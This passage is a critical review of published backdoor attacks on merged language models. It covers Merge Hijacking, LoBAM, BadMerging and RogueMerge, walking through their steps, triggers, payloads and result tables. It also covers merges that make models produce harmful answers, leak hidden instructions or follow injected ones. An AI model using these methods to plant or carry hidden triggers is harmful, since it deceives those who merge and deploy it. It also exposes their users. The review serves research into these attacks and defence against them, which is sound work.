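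These results show that a victim cannot easily protect a merge by giving an unfamiliar model little weight, because a coefficient low enough to disable the backdoor also removes the skill the victim wanted from the model.

The kind of trigger mattered far more to the ASR than to utility:

| Trigger | MRPC | QNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ("MG") | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence ("This model is under attack") | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
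| Grammatical pattern | 78.2% | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| Characters ("$$") | 54.2% | 56.0% | 53.4% |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn rare words more easily than special characters when trained with LoRA on few examples. They also suspect that sentences and grammatical patterns add meaning and structure that interfere with the backdoor. They did not test either explanation separately. The headline figure of 100% is for the most favourable of the four kinds of trigger.

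Deriving the backdoor vector from four datasets instead of one raised the ASR from about 87% to 100% and the merged model's QNLI score from 69.8% to 84.6%. The higher QNLI score fits the purpose of the first step, because a vector learned on a single task contains more that is specific to that task and disturbs the others. But each dataset contributed 125 examples in the standard design. If that held here, the vector from four datasets also came from four times as much data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

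The attacker's data overlapped with the merged tasks only on MRPC, which was both one of the four datasets behind the vector and the advertised task. The backdoor worked just as well on QNLI and the tweets, which played no part in the vector, so the overlap is less of a concern. Yuan and colleagues also tried each of the three tasks as the advertised one, and the ASR stayed at 100% every time.

They then left out the second or the fourth step. The table shows the merged model's attack success rate (ASR) before the slash and its utility after it.

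| Version of the attack | MRPC | QNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 100% / 74.2% | 100% / 84.6% | 100% / 84.8% |
| Without thinning (step 2) | 34.0% / 65.2% | 32.8% / 78.2% | 33.6% / 78.4% |
| Without final fine-tuning (step 4) | 100% / 70.4% | 100% / 72.2% | 100% / 78.4% |

The result for the second step is hard to reconcile with the method. Thinning leaves the vector unchanged on average, yet omitting it reduced the ASR by two thirds. In a separate experiment, the ASR was 100% at every density tried, from 30% to 80% of entries kept. The backdoor would therefore have to work perfectly with 80% of the entries but fail two times in three with all of them. Yuan and colleagues attribute the effect to noise in the unthinned vector, but reducing noise gradually should change the ASR gradually. Repeated runs between 80% and 100% would show whether the drop is real.

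The backdoor worked just as well without the fourth step, the final fine-tuning, so the vector from the first three steps carries it alone. Omitting that step lowered the score by 3.8 points on MRPC, the advertised task, but by 12.4 points on QNLI and 6.4 on the tweets, two tasks on which the attacker never trained. These results don't fit Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the final fine-tuning mainly helps the advertised task. The enlarged vector evidently disturbs other people's tasks, and the final fine-tuning somehow offsets most of the disturbance.

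### An odd result at a scaling of 1

The enlargement factor $\lambda$ should have a simple effect because it determines how much of the backdoor remains after dilution. The next table adds the share of the thinned vector that reaches the merged model, $c_{\text{atk}}\lambda$, for an equal merge of three models.

| $\lambda$ | Share in the merge | ASR on MRPC | ASR on QNLI and hate speech | Utility: MRPC, QNLI, hate speech |
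|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0% | 100% | 76.8%, 85.4%, 84.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 55.6% | 100% | 76.2%, 85.0%, 84.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% | 74.4%, 84.8%, 84.6% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 69.0%, 69.8%, 75.0% |

Without enlargement, the backdoor failed on every MRPC input and worked on every input for the other two tasks. The design would suggest the opposite, because the malicious constituent was trained on poisoned MRPC examples in both the first and fourth steps and on none from the other two tasks. In the other ablations, the ASR differs by at most a few points across the three tasks. Yuan and colleagues say only that the ASR rises with $\lambda$.

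One possible real cause is that most of the examples in the fourth step are clean and teach the model to answer MRPC questions with the correct label, which might outweigh a weakened payload on that task. But the benign constituents learned QNLI and hate speech from clean examples only, so the ordinary answer should have an even greater advantage on those two tasks.

The experiment also conflicts with the one on the number of tasks. In that experiment, an equal merge of six models with $\lambda$ at 2 also gives the merged model one third of the vector, but Yuan and colleagues report an ASR of 100%. The same share of the vector thus gave 0% on MRPC in one experiment and 100% in the other, even though the second included three more benign models that could interfere. An error in the table seems more likely than an undiscovered mechanism. If the MRPC column is right, the enlargement is essential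 to the attack. If the other two columns are right, the backdoor survives a merge of three without any enlargement, and its success must come from how the attacker derives the vector.

### The assumption of orthogonality

Yuan and colleagues justify the enlargement by geometry. They state that the thinned vector is orthogonal, or at a right angle, to the task vectors of the datasets from which it came. They then assume that it is also orthogonal to the task vectors of constituents the attacker has never seen. In symbols, the assumption is

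$$\Big\langle \sum_{j\neq \text{atk}} c_j\,\tau_j,\; b'\Big\rangle = 0$$

The benign models would then neither cancel the planted change nor add to it. Merging would only dilute it, and a large enough $\lambda$ would make up for the dilution.

Neither of the two papers they cite for this measured an angle. In one, LoBAM, Yin and colleagues rely on the earlier finding about separate layers, which comes from the other. In that paper, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in LoRA changes for Llama-2-7B and then deleted one part of the change at a time.

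In Liu and colleagues' first example, a mathematics model mentioned Amazon when asked about OpenAI. Deleting the LoRA change to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, cut the rate of these mentions from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the model's mathematics score. They took this as a sign that the backdoor and the ordinary task separate naturally.

A second backdoor, which made answers about Joe Biden negative, fits that interpretation less well because several parts of the network carried it. A clean model's answers scored 76.2 out of 100 for positivity, and the backdoored model's scored 31.8. Deleting the feed-forward part raised the backdoored model's score to 68.7, but deleting either of two parts of the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, also raised it, to 63.3 and 58.7. The test also provides little evidence of where the mathematical skill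 was stored, since the whole LoRA change had raised the mathematics score by only about 2.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues later measured the cosine similarity between attack vectors and benign task vectors directly. It averaged 0.006 for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and was equally close to zero for backdoors, which means the vectors were nearly at right angles. Zhang and colleagues did not report the angle for Merge Hijacking's vector, but the assumption probably holds approximately as a statement about geometry.

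It is a weaker statement than it sounds. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. For two random vectors with 60 million entries, the typical cosine is about 0.0001. Orthogonality also does not prevent the two changes from interfering. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}$ be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the model writes the payload, and let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives at the base model. To second order, the joint effect of the planted change and the task vector of constituent $j$ on this loss is

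$$c_{\text{atk}}\,\lambda\,c_j\; b'^{\top} H\,\tau_j$$

If the two changes are perpendicular, $b'^{\top}\tau_j=0$, but the expression containing $H$ can still be nonzero because $H$ weights and mixes the directions. Perpendicular changes can still pass through the same computation.

The ablations give evidence of such interference, at least by the backdoor with the ordinary tasks. At $\lambda=3$, where the merged model contains the thinned vector at its original size, utility was 14.8 points below the clean merge on QNLI and 10.8 points below it on hate speech. A vector unrelated to those tasks would not have reduced utility on them.

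The first step even works against independence. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), a study of defences on image models, distinguishes weights that matter to one task from weights that all tasks share. A backdoor in the shared weights can spread to other tasks through merging. The study uses this to explain why one backdoor grew stronger on images of house numbers after a merge with a clean model. Merge Hijacking looks for a response to the trigger that works across tasks, and such a response could plausibly lie in the shared weights. That would explain why the backdoor transfers so well and why enlarging it damages other tasks.

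According to Pawlak and colleagues, task vectors are additive only in a regime that depends on the model's size and the amount of pre-training. The constituent models in the main experiments came from brief LoRA training on 500 examples, so their task vectors were probably small, and the second-order term matters least for small changes. The assumption of additivity would be more likely to fail for constituents with more training.

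### Mathematics, code and other people's models

Yuan and colleagues also tested the attack on tasks that require long answers. They trained a malicious Llama-3.1-8B constituent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and merged it with a public model fine-tuned to write code. The ASR was 97.4% on GSM8K and 93.0% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Utility did not fall, as the merged model solved 63.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 61.5% for the clean merge, and 14% of the programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 12%.

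The tasks were harder than those in the main experiments, but the backdoor could survive the merge more easily. The merge had only two constituents, so with equal coefficients and $\lambda$ at 2, the merged model would contain the thinned vector at its original size. A vector of that size severely damaged utility in the scaling experiment but did no visible harm here, another sign that its effect depends on what the attacker merges it with.

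In another merge, both benign constituents were published mathematics models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one of them Nvidia's OpenMath2. The ASR was 81.2% on MRPC and 76.8% on GSM8K, still high enough to be useful to an attacker but the lowest figures for the full attack with its standard trigger and settings. Nvidia trained its model on a very large set of mathematics problems, so its task vector is probably much larger than those of the constituents that Yuan and colleagues trained themselves. The fall of about 20 points is consistent with benign task vectors interfering with the backdoor in proportion to their size, but a single merge cannot establish the cause.

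The merged model scored 75.2% on GSM8K, compared with 74.8% for the clean merge. On MRPC it scored 73.2%, compared with a reported 77.8% for the clean merge. The clean Llama-3-8B merge in the main experiment also scored exactly 77.8% on MRPC, although the two clean merges share neither a base model nor a constituent. The match may be a coincidence, or the figure may come from the earlier table. If it comes from the earlier table, the 4.6-point loss on MRPC is not based on a valid comparison.

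### A payload of one word

In the main experiments, every constituent model had learned to answer with a short label, such as "equivalent" or "not equivalent". The attack only had to make the merged model output "merging" instead of one of those labels, which is close to the problem that BadMerging solved for image classifiers. Errors also hardly compound over such a short payload. If each token is correct 95% of the time, a two-token payload comes out whole in about 90% of cases.

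Yuan and colleagues lengthened the payload in one experiment, and both the ASR and utility fell as it grew. They think the merged model had learned from its constituents to write only a few tokens and therefore cut the longer text short. Compounding errors would produce the same decline, and the reported rates do not distinguish the two explanations. Examining the outputs could show which occurred, since a model that stops early writes a correct beginning, while one that accumulates errors drifts into different words.

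The tests on mathematics and code show that the attack does not need constituents that habitually give short answers. Yuan and colleagues describe no change of payload for these tests, so they do not show that the attack can control a longer text. None of their experiments plants a long payload among constituents that write long answers, which is the case that matters most for ordinary assistants. The experiments also leave out open-ended conversation, where no list of expected answers narrows the choice. Zhang and colleagues later ran the attack with a web address as the payload, in merges that included a general instruction-following model, and measured an ASR of 0%.

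## Earlier attacks rerun on language models

That 0% contradicts the 89% to 100% that Yuan and colleagues measured for the same attack on three base models, one of which Zhang and colleagues also used. Both groups reran older attacks on merged language models. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues compared Merge Hijacking with BadNets, BadMerging and LoBAM. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared RogueMerge with LoBAM, Merge Hijacking and ordinary poisoned fine-tuning.

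In both papers, the researchers who reran the older attacks were also proposing a competing one. Researchers in that position tend to put more work into their own method than into its rivals, so an older attack's low score may be due as much to how it was rerun as to the attack itself.

### The 2025 reruns

Yuan and colleagues tested the older attacks in the same short-answer merges as their own attack, again with the trigger "MG" and the payload "merging". The table gives the ASR on MRPC, the sentence-comparison task the malicious model is advertised for, with Task Arithmetic as the merge method. The last column gives the published malicious model's MRPC score before merging, calculated from the changes the paper reports. Cells with three figures give results for Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, in that order.

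| Attack | ASR before merging | ASR after merging | Published model's score on MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 80.8%, 86.2%, 83.2% |
| BadNets | 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 77.2%, 79.8%, 76.4% |
| BadMerging without its optimised trigger | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 54.6%, 36.8%, 68.4% |
| LoBAM, $\lambda=2$ | 100% | 0.4%, 75.6%, 87.6% | 6.0%, 69.2%, 47.0% |
| LoBAM, $\lambda=3.5$ | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 17.8%, 0% |
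| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 80.8%, 85.8%, 82.8% |

BadNets is ordinary data poisoning, and merging removed its backdoor in every case.

Yuan and colleagues reran BadMerging without its optimised trigger, the half of the attack that exploits weaknesses already in the base model. They kept the feature-interpolation loss and applied it to the last hidden state, the list of values from which a language model scores the next token. This version failed to plant a backdoor, with an ASR of 0% even before merging, so the run could not test whether a BadMerging backdoor would survive a merge.

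Yuan and colleagues blame the failure on the loss, which they consider unsuitable for decoder-based models, the family that includes Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The missing trigger does not explain the failure, because when Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested the loss alone on image classifiers, the backdoor worked 100% of the time before merging, though at most 22% afterwards.

For a payload of one word, that explanation is doubtful. These models compute the scores of all possible next tokens by multiplying the last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$. If fine-tuning leaves $W$ unchanged, mixing the hidden states of the malicious model and the base model gives

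$$W\big(p\,h_{\text{atk}}+(1-p)\,h_{\text{base}}\big)=p\,W h_{\text{atk}}+(1-p)\,W h_{\text{base}}$$

which is a weighted average of the two models' token scores. Training can raise the malicious model's share until the payload token wins, just as it does with image labels. A fault in the adaptation, or too little training, seems a likelier cause than the architecture, although this is conjecture. The published model's scores point the same way. On Qwen-7B it got only 36.8% of the MRPC questions right, so the training had damaged the model without planting anything in it.

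LoBAM's result depended on how much the attacker enlarged the backdoor vector. In an equal merge of three models, $\lambda=2$ leaves the merged model with 67% of the original vector and $\lambda=3.5$ leaves it with 117%. At the higher setting, merging no longer weakens the backdoor, so one would expect an ASR of 100%.

The damage shows in the published model, which at $\lambda=3.5$ answered no MRPC question correctly on two of the three base models. MRPC has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 0% means that the model was writing something other than either answer. It may have been writing the payload on every input, with or without the trigger. Counting how often "merging" appears in responses to ordinary prompts would show whether it was. Whatever the cause, a victim who tried the model on a few examples would discard it.

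The merged model also performed worse, with a larger drop on Llama-3-8B than on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-8B at $\lambda=3.5$, its score for hate speech was 60.8%, compared with 85.8% for the clean merge. On Mistral-7B, the same score fell from 93.0% to 91.2%.

The three base models gave very different results at $\lambda=2$, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain why. If the backdoor switches on abruptly at a certain strength, Llama-3-8B could lie just below that point and the other two just above it. Testing more values of $\lambda$ would show whether such a threshold exists. Strength cannot be the only factor, because Merge Hijacking also scales its vector by 2 and reached 100% on Llama-3-8B in the same merge. Merge Hijacking differs from LoBAM in the data used to produce the vector, the random thinning and the final fine-tuning.

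### The 2026 reruns

Zhang and colleagues used more demanding tasks. They merged four Llama-3-8B models, trained to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems, answer questions in many languages and answer medical questions. The trigger was the invented word "GoodMagic" and the payload was the address "www.google.com". An attack counted as successful if the output contained the whole address.

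In this set-up, the attacker advertises the malicious constituent as the instruction-following model. Attack prompts from an instruction-following test count as in-domain, and those from the other three tasks count as out-of-domain. Each task had 100 prompts. In the table, the in-domain ASR comes before the slash.

| Attack | Task Arithmetic | TIES | DELLA | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean merge) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
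| Plain fine-tuning | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Merge Hijacking | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| LoBAM | 13% / 38.7% | 26% / 69.7% | 45% / 73.7% | 6% / 25.3% |

Plain fine-tuning means training on ordinary and poisoned examples together, which is essentially what BadNets does. This attack's failure is the best-supported result in the two papers. Between them, the two groups tested it with all six merge methods and on three base models, and the ASR after merging was 0% every time.

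Zhang and colleagues write that all the baselines had an ASR of 100% before merging, but they give no table of pre-merge rates, so readers cannot check this for each attack. Pre-merge rates matter for interpreting results such as the 2025 BadMerging rerun, because an ASR of zero after merging does not show that merging disabled the backdoor if the backdoor never worked.

RogueMerge does not rerun BadMerging, on the grounds that BadMerging's mechanism is incompatible with text generation. This judgement carries some weight because the two papers have the same first author. As a result of the omission, neither paper tests an optimised text trigger in a merge.

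LoBAM is an exception to the general statement that the older attacks collapse. With 100 prompts, an observed rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 21%, so chance cannot explain the gap between 13% under Task Arithmetic and 45% under DELLA. A backdoor that writes a web address in response to nearly three quarters of the prompts from other people's tasks is serious.

LoBAM worked better on out-of-domain prompts than on in-domain ones under every merge method. The way Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack may explain this. Yin and colleagues originally trained the poisoned and clean models on the same task and enlarged the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues instead derived the difference from a separate auxiliary dataset (their example is mathematics) and added it to a clean instruction-following model. The planted response may therefore have been tied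 to mathematics prompts, which count as out-of-domain here. The paper gives only an average across mathematics, multilingual and medical prompts, so readers cannot check this explanation from its results.

In the reruns, the attacks also made the malicious constituent worse at following instructions. Zhang and colleagues express this skill as a percentage of the base model's. A clean constituent reached 226%, the Merge Hijacking one 162% and the LoBAM one 71%. The base model got 20.3% of the test prompts right, so these figures correspond to about 46%, 33% and 14% of prompts. The LoBAM constituent was worse at its advertised task than the base model, so few people would choose it for a merge.

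### Two results for Merge Hijacking

In the rerun, the malicious Merge Hijacking model lost skill. This is a second disagreement with the original paper, where the malicious and clean models scored almost the same before merging. Whatever changed between the two papers affected both the backdoor and the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The table compares the original experiments with the rerun.

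| | 2025, original | 2026, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| Training examples per task | 500, seen four times | 20,000, seen once |
| Constituents | 3 (2 to 6 in one test) | 4 |
| Answer format | short labels | mostly free text |
| Payload | "merging" | "www.google.com" |
| Merge coefficients | add up to 1 | 0.3 for each benign constituent |
| Auxiliary data behind the backdoor vector | four datasets, 20% poisoned | one dataset, half poisoned |
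| Test prompts per task | 500 | 100 |
| ASR after merging | 89% to 100% | 0% |

Judging by the original paper, neither the extra constituent nor the lower coefficient should have removed the backdoor on its own. If the malicious constituent's coefficient was also 0.3 and Zhang and colleagues kept the enlargement factor of 2, the merged model received 60% of the backdoor vector, close to the 67% in an equal merge of three. Yuan and colleagues reported an ASR of 100% even with six constituents, when the merged model received only a third of the vector.

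The same goes for the single auxiliary dataset, which lowered the ASR only to about 87% in the original paper, and for long answers, since the attack reached 93% or more on mathematics and code. Each test changed one condition and left the others favourable to the attacker. Together, the changes could weaken the attack more than any one of them alone, but the gap between 87% and 0% is large.

LoBAM partly succeeded in the 2026 merges, which leaves fewer possible explanations for the results. According to the appendix of Zhang and colleagues, both adapted attacks derive their backdoor vector from auxiliary data in the same way. LoBAM adds an enlarged version of the vector to a finished instruction-following model. Merge Hijacking adds it to the base model and then fine-tunes that model to follow instructions.

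A vector made in this way produced the address on up to 74% of prompts in one attack and on none in the other. Both attacks used the same payload, benign constituents and merge methods. These shared conditions make an attack harder, but they cannot by themselves reduce the ASR to zero. The difference probably comes from how each attack uses the vector after creating it. There are three possible explanations, all of them conjecture.

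One possible explanation is attack strength. Zhang and colleagues searched for LoBAM's enlargement factor, and Yin and colleagues had searched between 4 and 10 on image models. Merge Hijacking's standard factor is 2. LoBAM had also failed at a factor of 2 on Llama-3-8B in the 2025 reruns, with an ASR of 0.4%. If a vector of this size is too weak for Llama-3-8B, the 2026 result is normal, and Merge Hijacking's 100% ASR needs explaining. Testing both attacks with the same factor in the same merge would separate the effect of strength from that of the rest of the design.

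The rerun may also have left out the thinning step. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the original settings, but their description goes straight from the subtraction to the base model without mentioning thinning. In the original paper, leaving that step out lowered the ASR to about a third, for no clear reason. Running the 2026 merge with and without thinning would check both the rerun and the earlier finding.

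The final fine-tuning is the explanation that best fits the evidence. The malicious constituent's task vector is $\lambda b'+u$, where $b'$ is the thinned backdoor vector and $u$ is the change from this last stage. In 2025 the last stage used 500 examples, and $u$ was probably small. In 2026 the constituents were trained on 20,000 examples, which could gradually remove the effect of $b'$. Some of the examples were poisoned, so the model would learn the backdoor again as part of $u$, which is not scaled up by $\lambda$. The published model would then have an ASR of 100%, as reported, but merging would weaken its backdoor as it does one from ordinary poisoning, reducing the ASR to 0%.

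Repeating the 2026 merge with both Yuan and colleagues' finished model and the version from before its final fine-tuning could confirm or refute this. Yuan and colleagues still measured an ASR of 100% when they merged the earlier version. If the backdoor worked after the 2026 merge with the earlier version but not with the finished model, the final fine-tuning would be the cause. If it failed with both, the vector itself would be too weak.

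Larger training sets may also have moved the benign models further from the base model, which would make them interfere more with the backdoor, as heavily trained public models seemed to do in the original paper. Even RogueMerge, which Zhang and colleagues trained to withstand interference, fell from 99.3% to 85.5% when they raised the benign coefficients from 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.5. Training the benign models on 500 and on 20,000 examples, while keeping the malicious one fixed, would directly measure the effect of training set size.

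An error in one of the papers would also explain the conflict. Some figures in the original look miscopied, and the rerun's pre-merge rates are not available. The most useful replication would start from the 2025 set-up, check that the ASR is near 100%, and then change one row of the table at a time until it matches the 2026 set-up. Finding the row at which the attack fails would be much more informative than running another pair of complete experiments.

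### Whether small errors add up

Zhang and colleagues attribute the zeros to small errors that compound as the model writes one token after another. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the merged model writes token $i$ of the payload correctly, given the trigger and the correct tokens before it. The whole payload of $n$ tokens then appears at the start of the answer with probability

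$$P=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n$$

If all the tokens are equally hard, each has a probability of $P^{1/n}$. The number of tokens in the address depends on how the model splits text, and the paper does not give it. This calculation assumes five, which probably favors the argument because errors compound less over fewer tokens.

No successes in 100 prompts does not prove that $P$ is exactly zero. The largest value that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves $(1-P)^{100}=0.05$ and is about 3%. The probability per token is then at most

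$$0.03^{1/5}\approx 0.50$$

Before merging, the ASR was reportedly 100%, so every token had a probability close to 1. Merging must have cut that probability by at least half at each step. Pooling all 400 prompts from the four tasks lowers the upper limit on the merged model's token probability to about 0.38.

If each token came out correctly 95% of the time, a five-token payload would still come out whole 77% of the time. At 80% per token, it would do so 33% of the time. Compounding can turn a moderate loss into a larger one, but the rate reaches zero over five tokens only if the loss at each token is already severe, and compounding doesn't explain that loss.

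The tokens are also unlikely to be equally hard to produce. Once a model with this backdoor has written "www", it can easily continue with the rest of the address. Starting the address instead of answering the user's question is harder. If merging mainly prevents the model from starting, the length of the payload hardly matters, and it is more accurate to say that the trigger no longer works.

A test could distinguish these two accounts without new training. It would give the merged model a triggered prompt followed by the first few tokens of the address and record the probability of the next token. If the cause is compounding, that probability should be somewhat reduced at every position, whereas if the trigger no longer works, it should be near zero for the first token and high after that. Zhang and colleagues count only complete addresses, so their figures cannot show where the outputs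 went wrong.

Other results are also evidence against compounding as the main cause. In the 2025 reruns, BadNets only had to make the model output the word "merging", yet it failed on all 500 prompts of each task. Even if the word is two tokens long, the same calculation gives a probability per token below 8%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues saw the ASR of BadNets fall from 100% to 5% or less on image classifiers, which make a single prediction, so nothing can compound. Ordinary backdoors evidently fail after merging whether or not the model generates its output step by step.

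Some attacks in the 2026 merges succeeded with the same address. LoBAM's best result was 73.7%, which corresponds to about 94% per token over five tokens, and RogueMerge produced the address almost every time. Generating text one token at a time therefore does not prevent a model from producing a payload of this length when the planted change is strong enough or suitably trained.

The argument is stronger for long payloads. If each token had a 99% chance of being correct, a 50-token text would be fully correct about 61% of the time and a 200-token text only 13% of the time. An attacker who wanted the merged model to recite a fixed paragraph would need almost perfect control of every word.

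### Differences between images and text

The reruns support fewer differences between language models and image classifiers than the papers propose. Ordinary poisoning fails after merging in both. BadMerging cannot be validly compared across the two, because its only language-model version had no backdoor before the merge.

The published results for LoBAM do show a gap between image classifiers and language models. Yin and colleagues measured an ASR of 71% to 100% on image classifiers, while the reruns on language models range from almost nothing to 100%. However, the attacks differed. On images, Yin and colleagues trained the malicious model with BadMerging's method, which includes a trigger patch optimised against the base model. Both language-model versions used a fixed word that was either invented or rare.

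Zhu and colleagues tried LoBAM's optimised patch on a model that the attacker had never modified and found that the patch alone produced much of the attack's effect. In the language model tests, the clean merged model never wrote the address when given the trigger "GoodMagic". With a trigger like this, the weights have to produce the entire effect, and this is the best-supported explanation for the weaker results on text.

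The gap is between the attacks that people have tried, and may not reflect a difference between images and text themselves. Running LoBAM on an image classifier with an arbitrary fixed patch would show how much of the gap remains. It might shrink a lot, because even Pawlak and colleagues' combined backdoor vectors worked poorly with a fixed patch, although their low merge coefficient may have contributed.

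The reruns also suggest that LoBAM transfers less reliably between language models than between image models. The same setting gave 0.4% on one base language model and 87.6% on another, while on three sizes of the image model CLIP, LoBAM stayed above 94% with plain averaging, Task Arithmetic and TIES. But the comparison is not fair, because Yin and colleagues chose the enlargement factor by an automatic search, while Yuan and colleagues fixed it in advance.

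Utility is even harder to compare. The language-model reruns showed that LoBAM can wreck the model the attacker publishes, but Yin and colleagues did not check for such damage on images.

Zhang and colleagues also argue from the shape of the output space. A classifier divides all possible inputs among a fixed set of labels, so each label covers a broad region, and a shift in the weights often leaves an input inside the right one. In text generation, the outputs that satisfy an attacker form small, scattered regions, and a slight shift in the weights is enough to move the output outside them. This is plausible, but they support it only with a schematic drawing, not measurements. One could test it by shifting the trained weights of a backdoored classifier and a backdoored language model along the task vectors of benign constituents, in steps of equal relative size, and recording how far each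 moves before the payload disappears. The two distances might be similar for a one-word payload.

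## Refusals, harmful answers and leaked text as the planted behaviour

A fixed text such as a web address is easy to score because the output either contains it or does not. But much of what an attacker might want from a merged model has no fixed wording. A model can comply with a harmful request in many ways, and the confidential instructions it might leak differ between products. Zhang and colleagues tested three such payloads with RogueMerge, their attack that trains the malicious model against simulated merges. They aimed to make the merged model comply with harmful requests, reveal its hidden instructions, or obey instructions that someone had inserted into the user's text.

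### Scoring by difference from the clean merge

Each payload needs its own measure of success. For harmful answers, Zhang and colleagues used WildGuard, an open model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. For slipped-in instructions, they scored how well the model did the task it was told to switch to. They used exact matching only for leaked instructions, where the correct text is known for each prompt but differs between prompts.

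Clean merges sometimes produce these payloads too. On Llama-3-8B, they gave harmful answers to 1% to 36% of the attack prompts, depending on the prompts and the merge method. They leaked their instructions in 6% to 11% of cases and scored 22% to 35% on the slipped-in tasks. The effect of the attack on these payloads is therefore the increase over the clean merge's rate. The clean rate for the web address was zero, so its ASR can be used without subtracting a baseline.

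Taking the difference also removes part of the judge's error. Let $t$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

$$r=s\,t+f\,(1-t)$$

and the difference between the attacked and the clean merge is

$$r_{\text{atk}}-r_{\text{clean}}=(s-f)\,(t_{\text{atk}}-t_{\text{clean}})$$

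A judge with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$ would measure a true rise of 60 points as 51. If its error rates are the same for both models' answers, its errors shrink the difference but cannot create one. The error rates may differ if the attack also changes the style of the answers.

The table gives average rates over Task Arithmetic, TIES, DELLA and AIM, with in-domain prompts before the slash and out-of-domain prompts after it.

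| | Harmful answers | Leaked instructions | Slipped-in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean merge | 2.0% / 27.0% | 7.8% / 8.0% | 29.5% / 34.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.0% / 39.9% | 11.0% / 14.4% | 42.8% / 39.0% |
| Merge Hijacking | 3.8% / 40.8% | 16.3% / 20.6% | 43.3% / 42.0% |
| LoBAM | 18.5% / 53.5% | 39.8% / 39.4% | 42.3% / 44.4% |
| RogueMerge | 77.3% / 68.3% | 78.0% / 78.9% | 48.3% / 47.3% |

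Plain fine-tuning and Merge Hijacking never made these merged models write the web address, but both raised every rate in the table. An open-ended payload evidently partly survives merging, whereas a fixed text disappears.

### Harmful answers with a safety-tuned model in the merge

For the jailbreaking tests, Zhang and colleagues added a fifth model to the four they usually merged, one fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. They meant this as a stress test, since the attack then has to overcome safety training within the merge. The malicious model was again the instruction-following one.

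The attacker trained on simple harmful requests from one public dataset. The in-domain test used 100 other requests from that dataset. The out-of-domain test used 300 prompts from three other collections, some of which contain jailbreaks that users wrote to get around a model's safety training. These prompts are therefore harder for the model to refuse, and the clean merge complies with more of them.

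| Merge method | In-domain, clean → attacked | Rise | Out-of-domain, clean → attacked | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 3% → 76% | 73 | 18.3% → 67.7% | 49.4 |
| TIES | 2% → 92% | 90 | 36.3% → 72.3% | 36.0 |
| DELLA | 1% → 54% | 53 | 20.3% → 61.3% | 41.0 |
| AIM | 2% → 87% | 85 | 33.0% → 71.7% | 38.7 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 1% → 80% | 79 | 32.0% → 72.3% | 40.3 |
| DARE | 2% → 89% | 87 | 26.7% → 66.3% | 39.6 |

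TIES shares the highest attacked rate on out-of-domain prompts but shows the smallest rise, because its clean merge already complied with more than a third of them. The attack also had fewer refusals left to overturn there. Dividing the rise by the share of prompts that the clean merge resisted corrects for this:

$$\frac{r_{\text{atk}}-r_{\text{clean}}}{1-r_{\text{clean}}}$$

On unfamiliar prompts, the attack overturned between 51% and 60% of the refusals, whichever of the six methods the victim used.

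The methods differ much more on in-domain prompts, where the attack reached only 54% under DELLA. Zhang and colleagues think DELLA's sampling discards important parts of the planted change. But DARE also discards entries at random, and the attack reached 89% under it. If the two methods dropped similar shares of entries, the difference would have to come from DELLA's preference for dropping small ones, which would mean that much of this attack depends on small weight changes.

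The paper's headline claim is a rise from 20% to 80% over earlier attacks. This roughly matches the in-domain averages, which were 18.5% for LoBAM and 77.3% for RogueMerge. RogueMerge's lead was much smaller on out-of-domain prompts, where it reached 68.3% and LoBAM reached 53.5%.

The weaker attacks had almost no effect on plain requests but added about 13 points on out-of-domain prompts. One explanation is that a merged model is more likely to refuse than comply by a margin that varies from prompt to prompt. A weak attack would then lower every margin slightly and change the outcome only where the margin was already small. User-written jailbreaks are designed to make this margin small. By contrast, when the planted behaviour is writing a web address, no clean model is close to doing it.

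Some of the rise may not come from harmful training. Zhang and colleagues measured a harmful-answer rate of 19.4% over all 400 prompts in a merge whose malicious constituent carried only the web-address backdoor. The clean rates under Task Arithmetic combine to 14.5%. Chance could explain much of that gap, but the gap is still a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

The attack did better on Qwen-2.5-7B. Under Task Arithmetic, harmful answers rose from 1% to 100% on in-domain prompts and from 16.3% to 79.3% on out-of-domain ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being better at following instructions. On two newer models, Qwen3 and IBM's Granite3.3-8B, the attacked merges gave harmful answers to 80.0% and 79.3% of all prompts, but the paper gives no clean rates for comparison.

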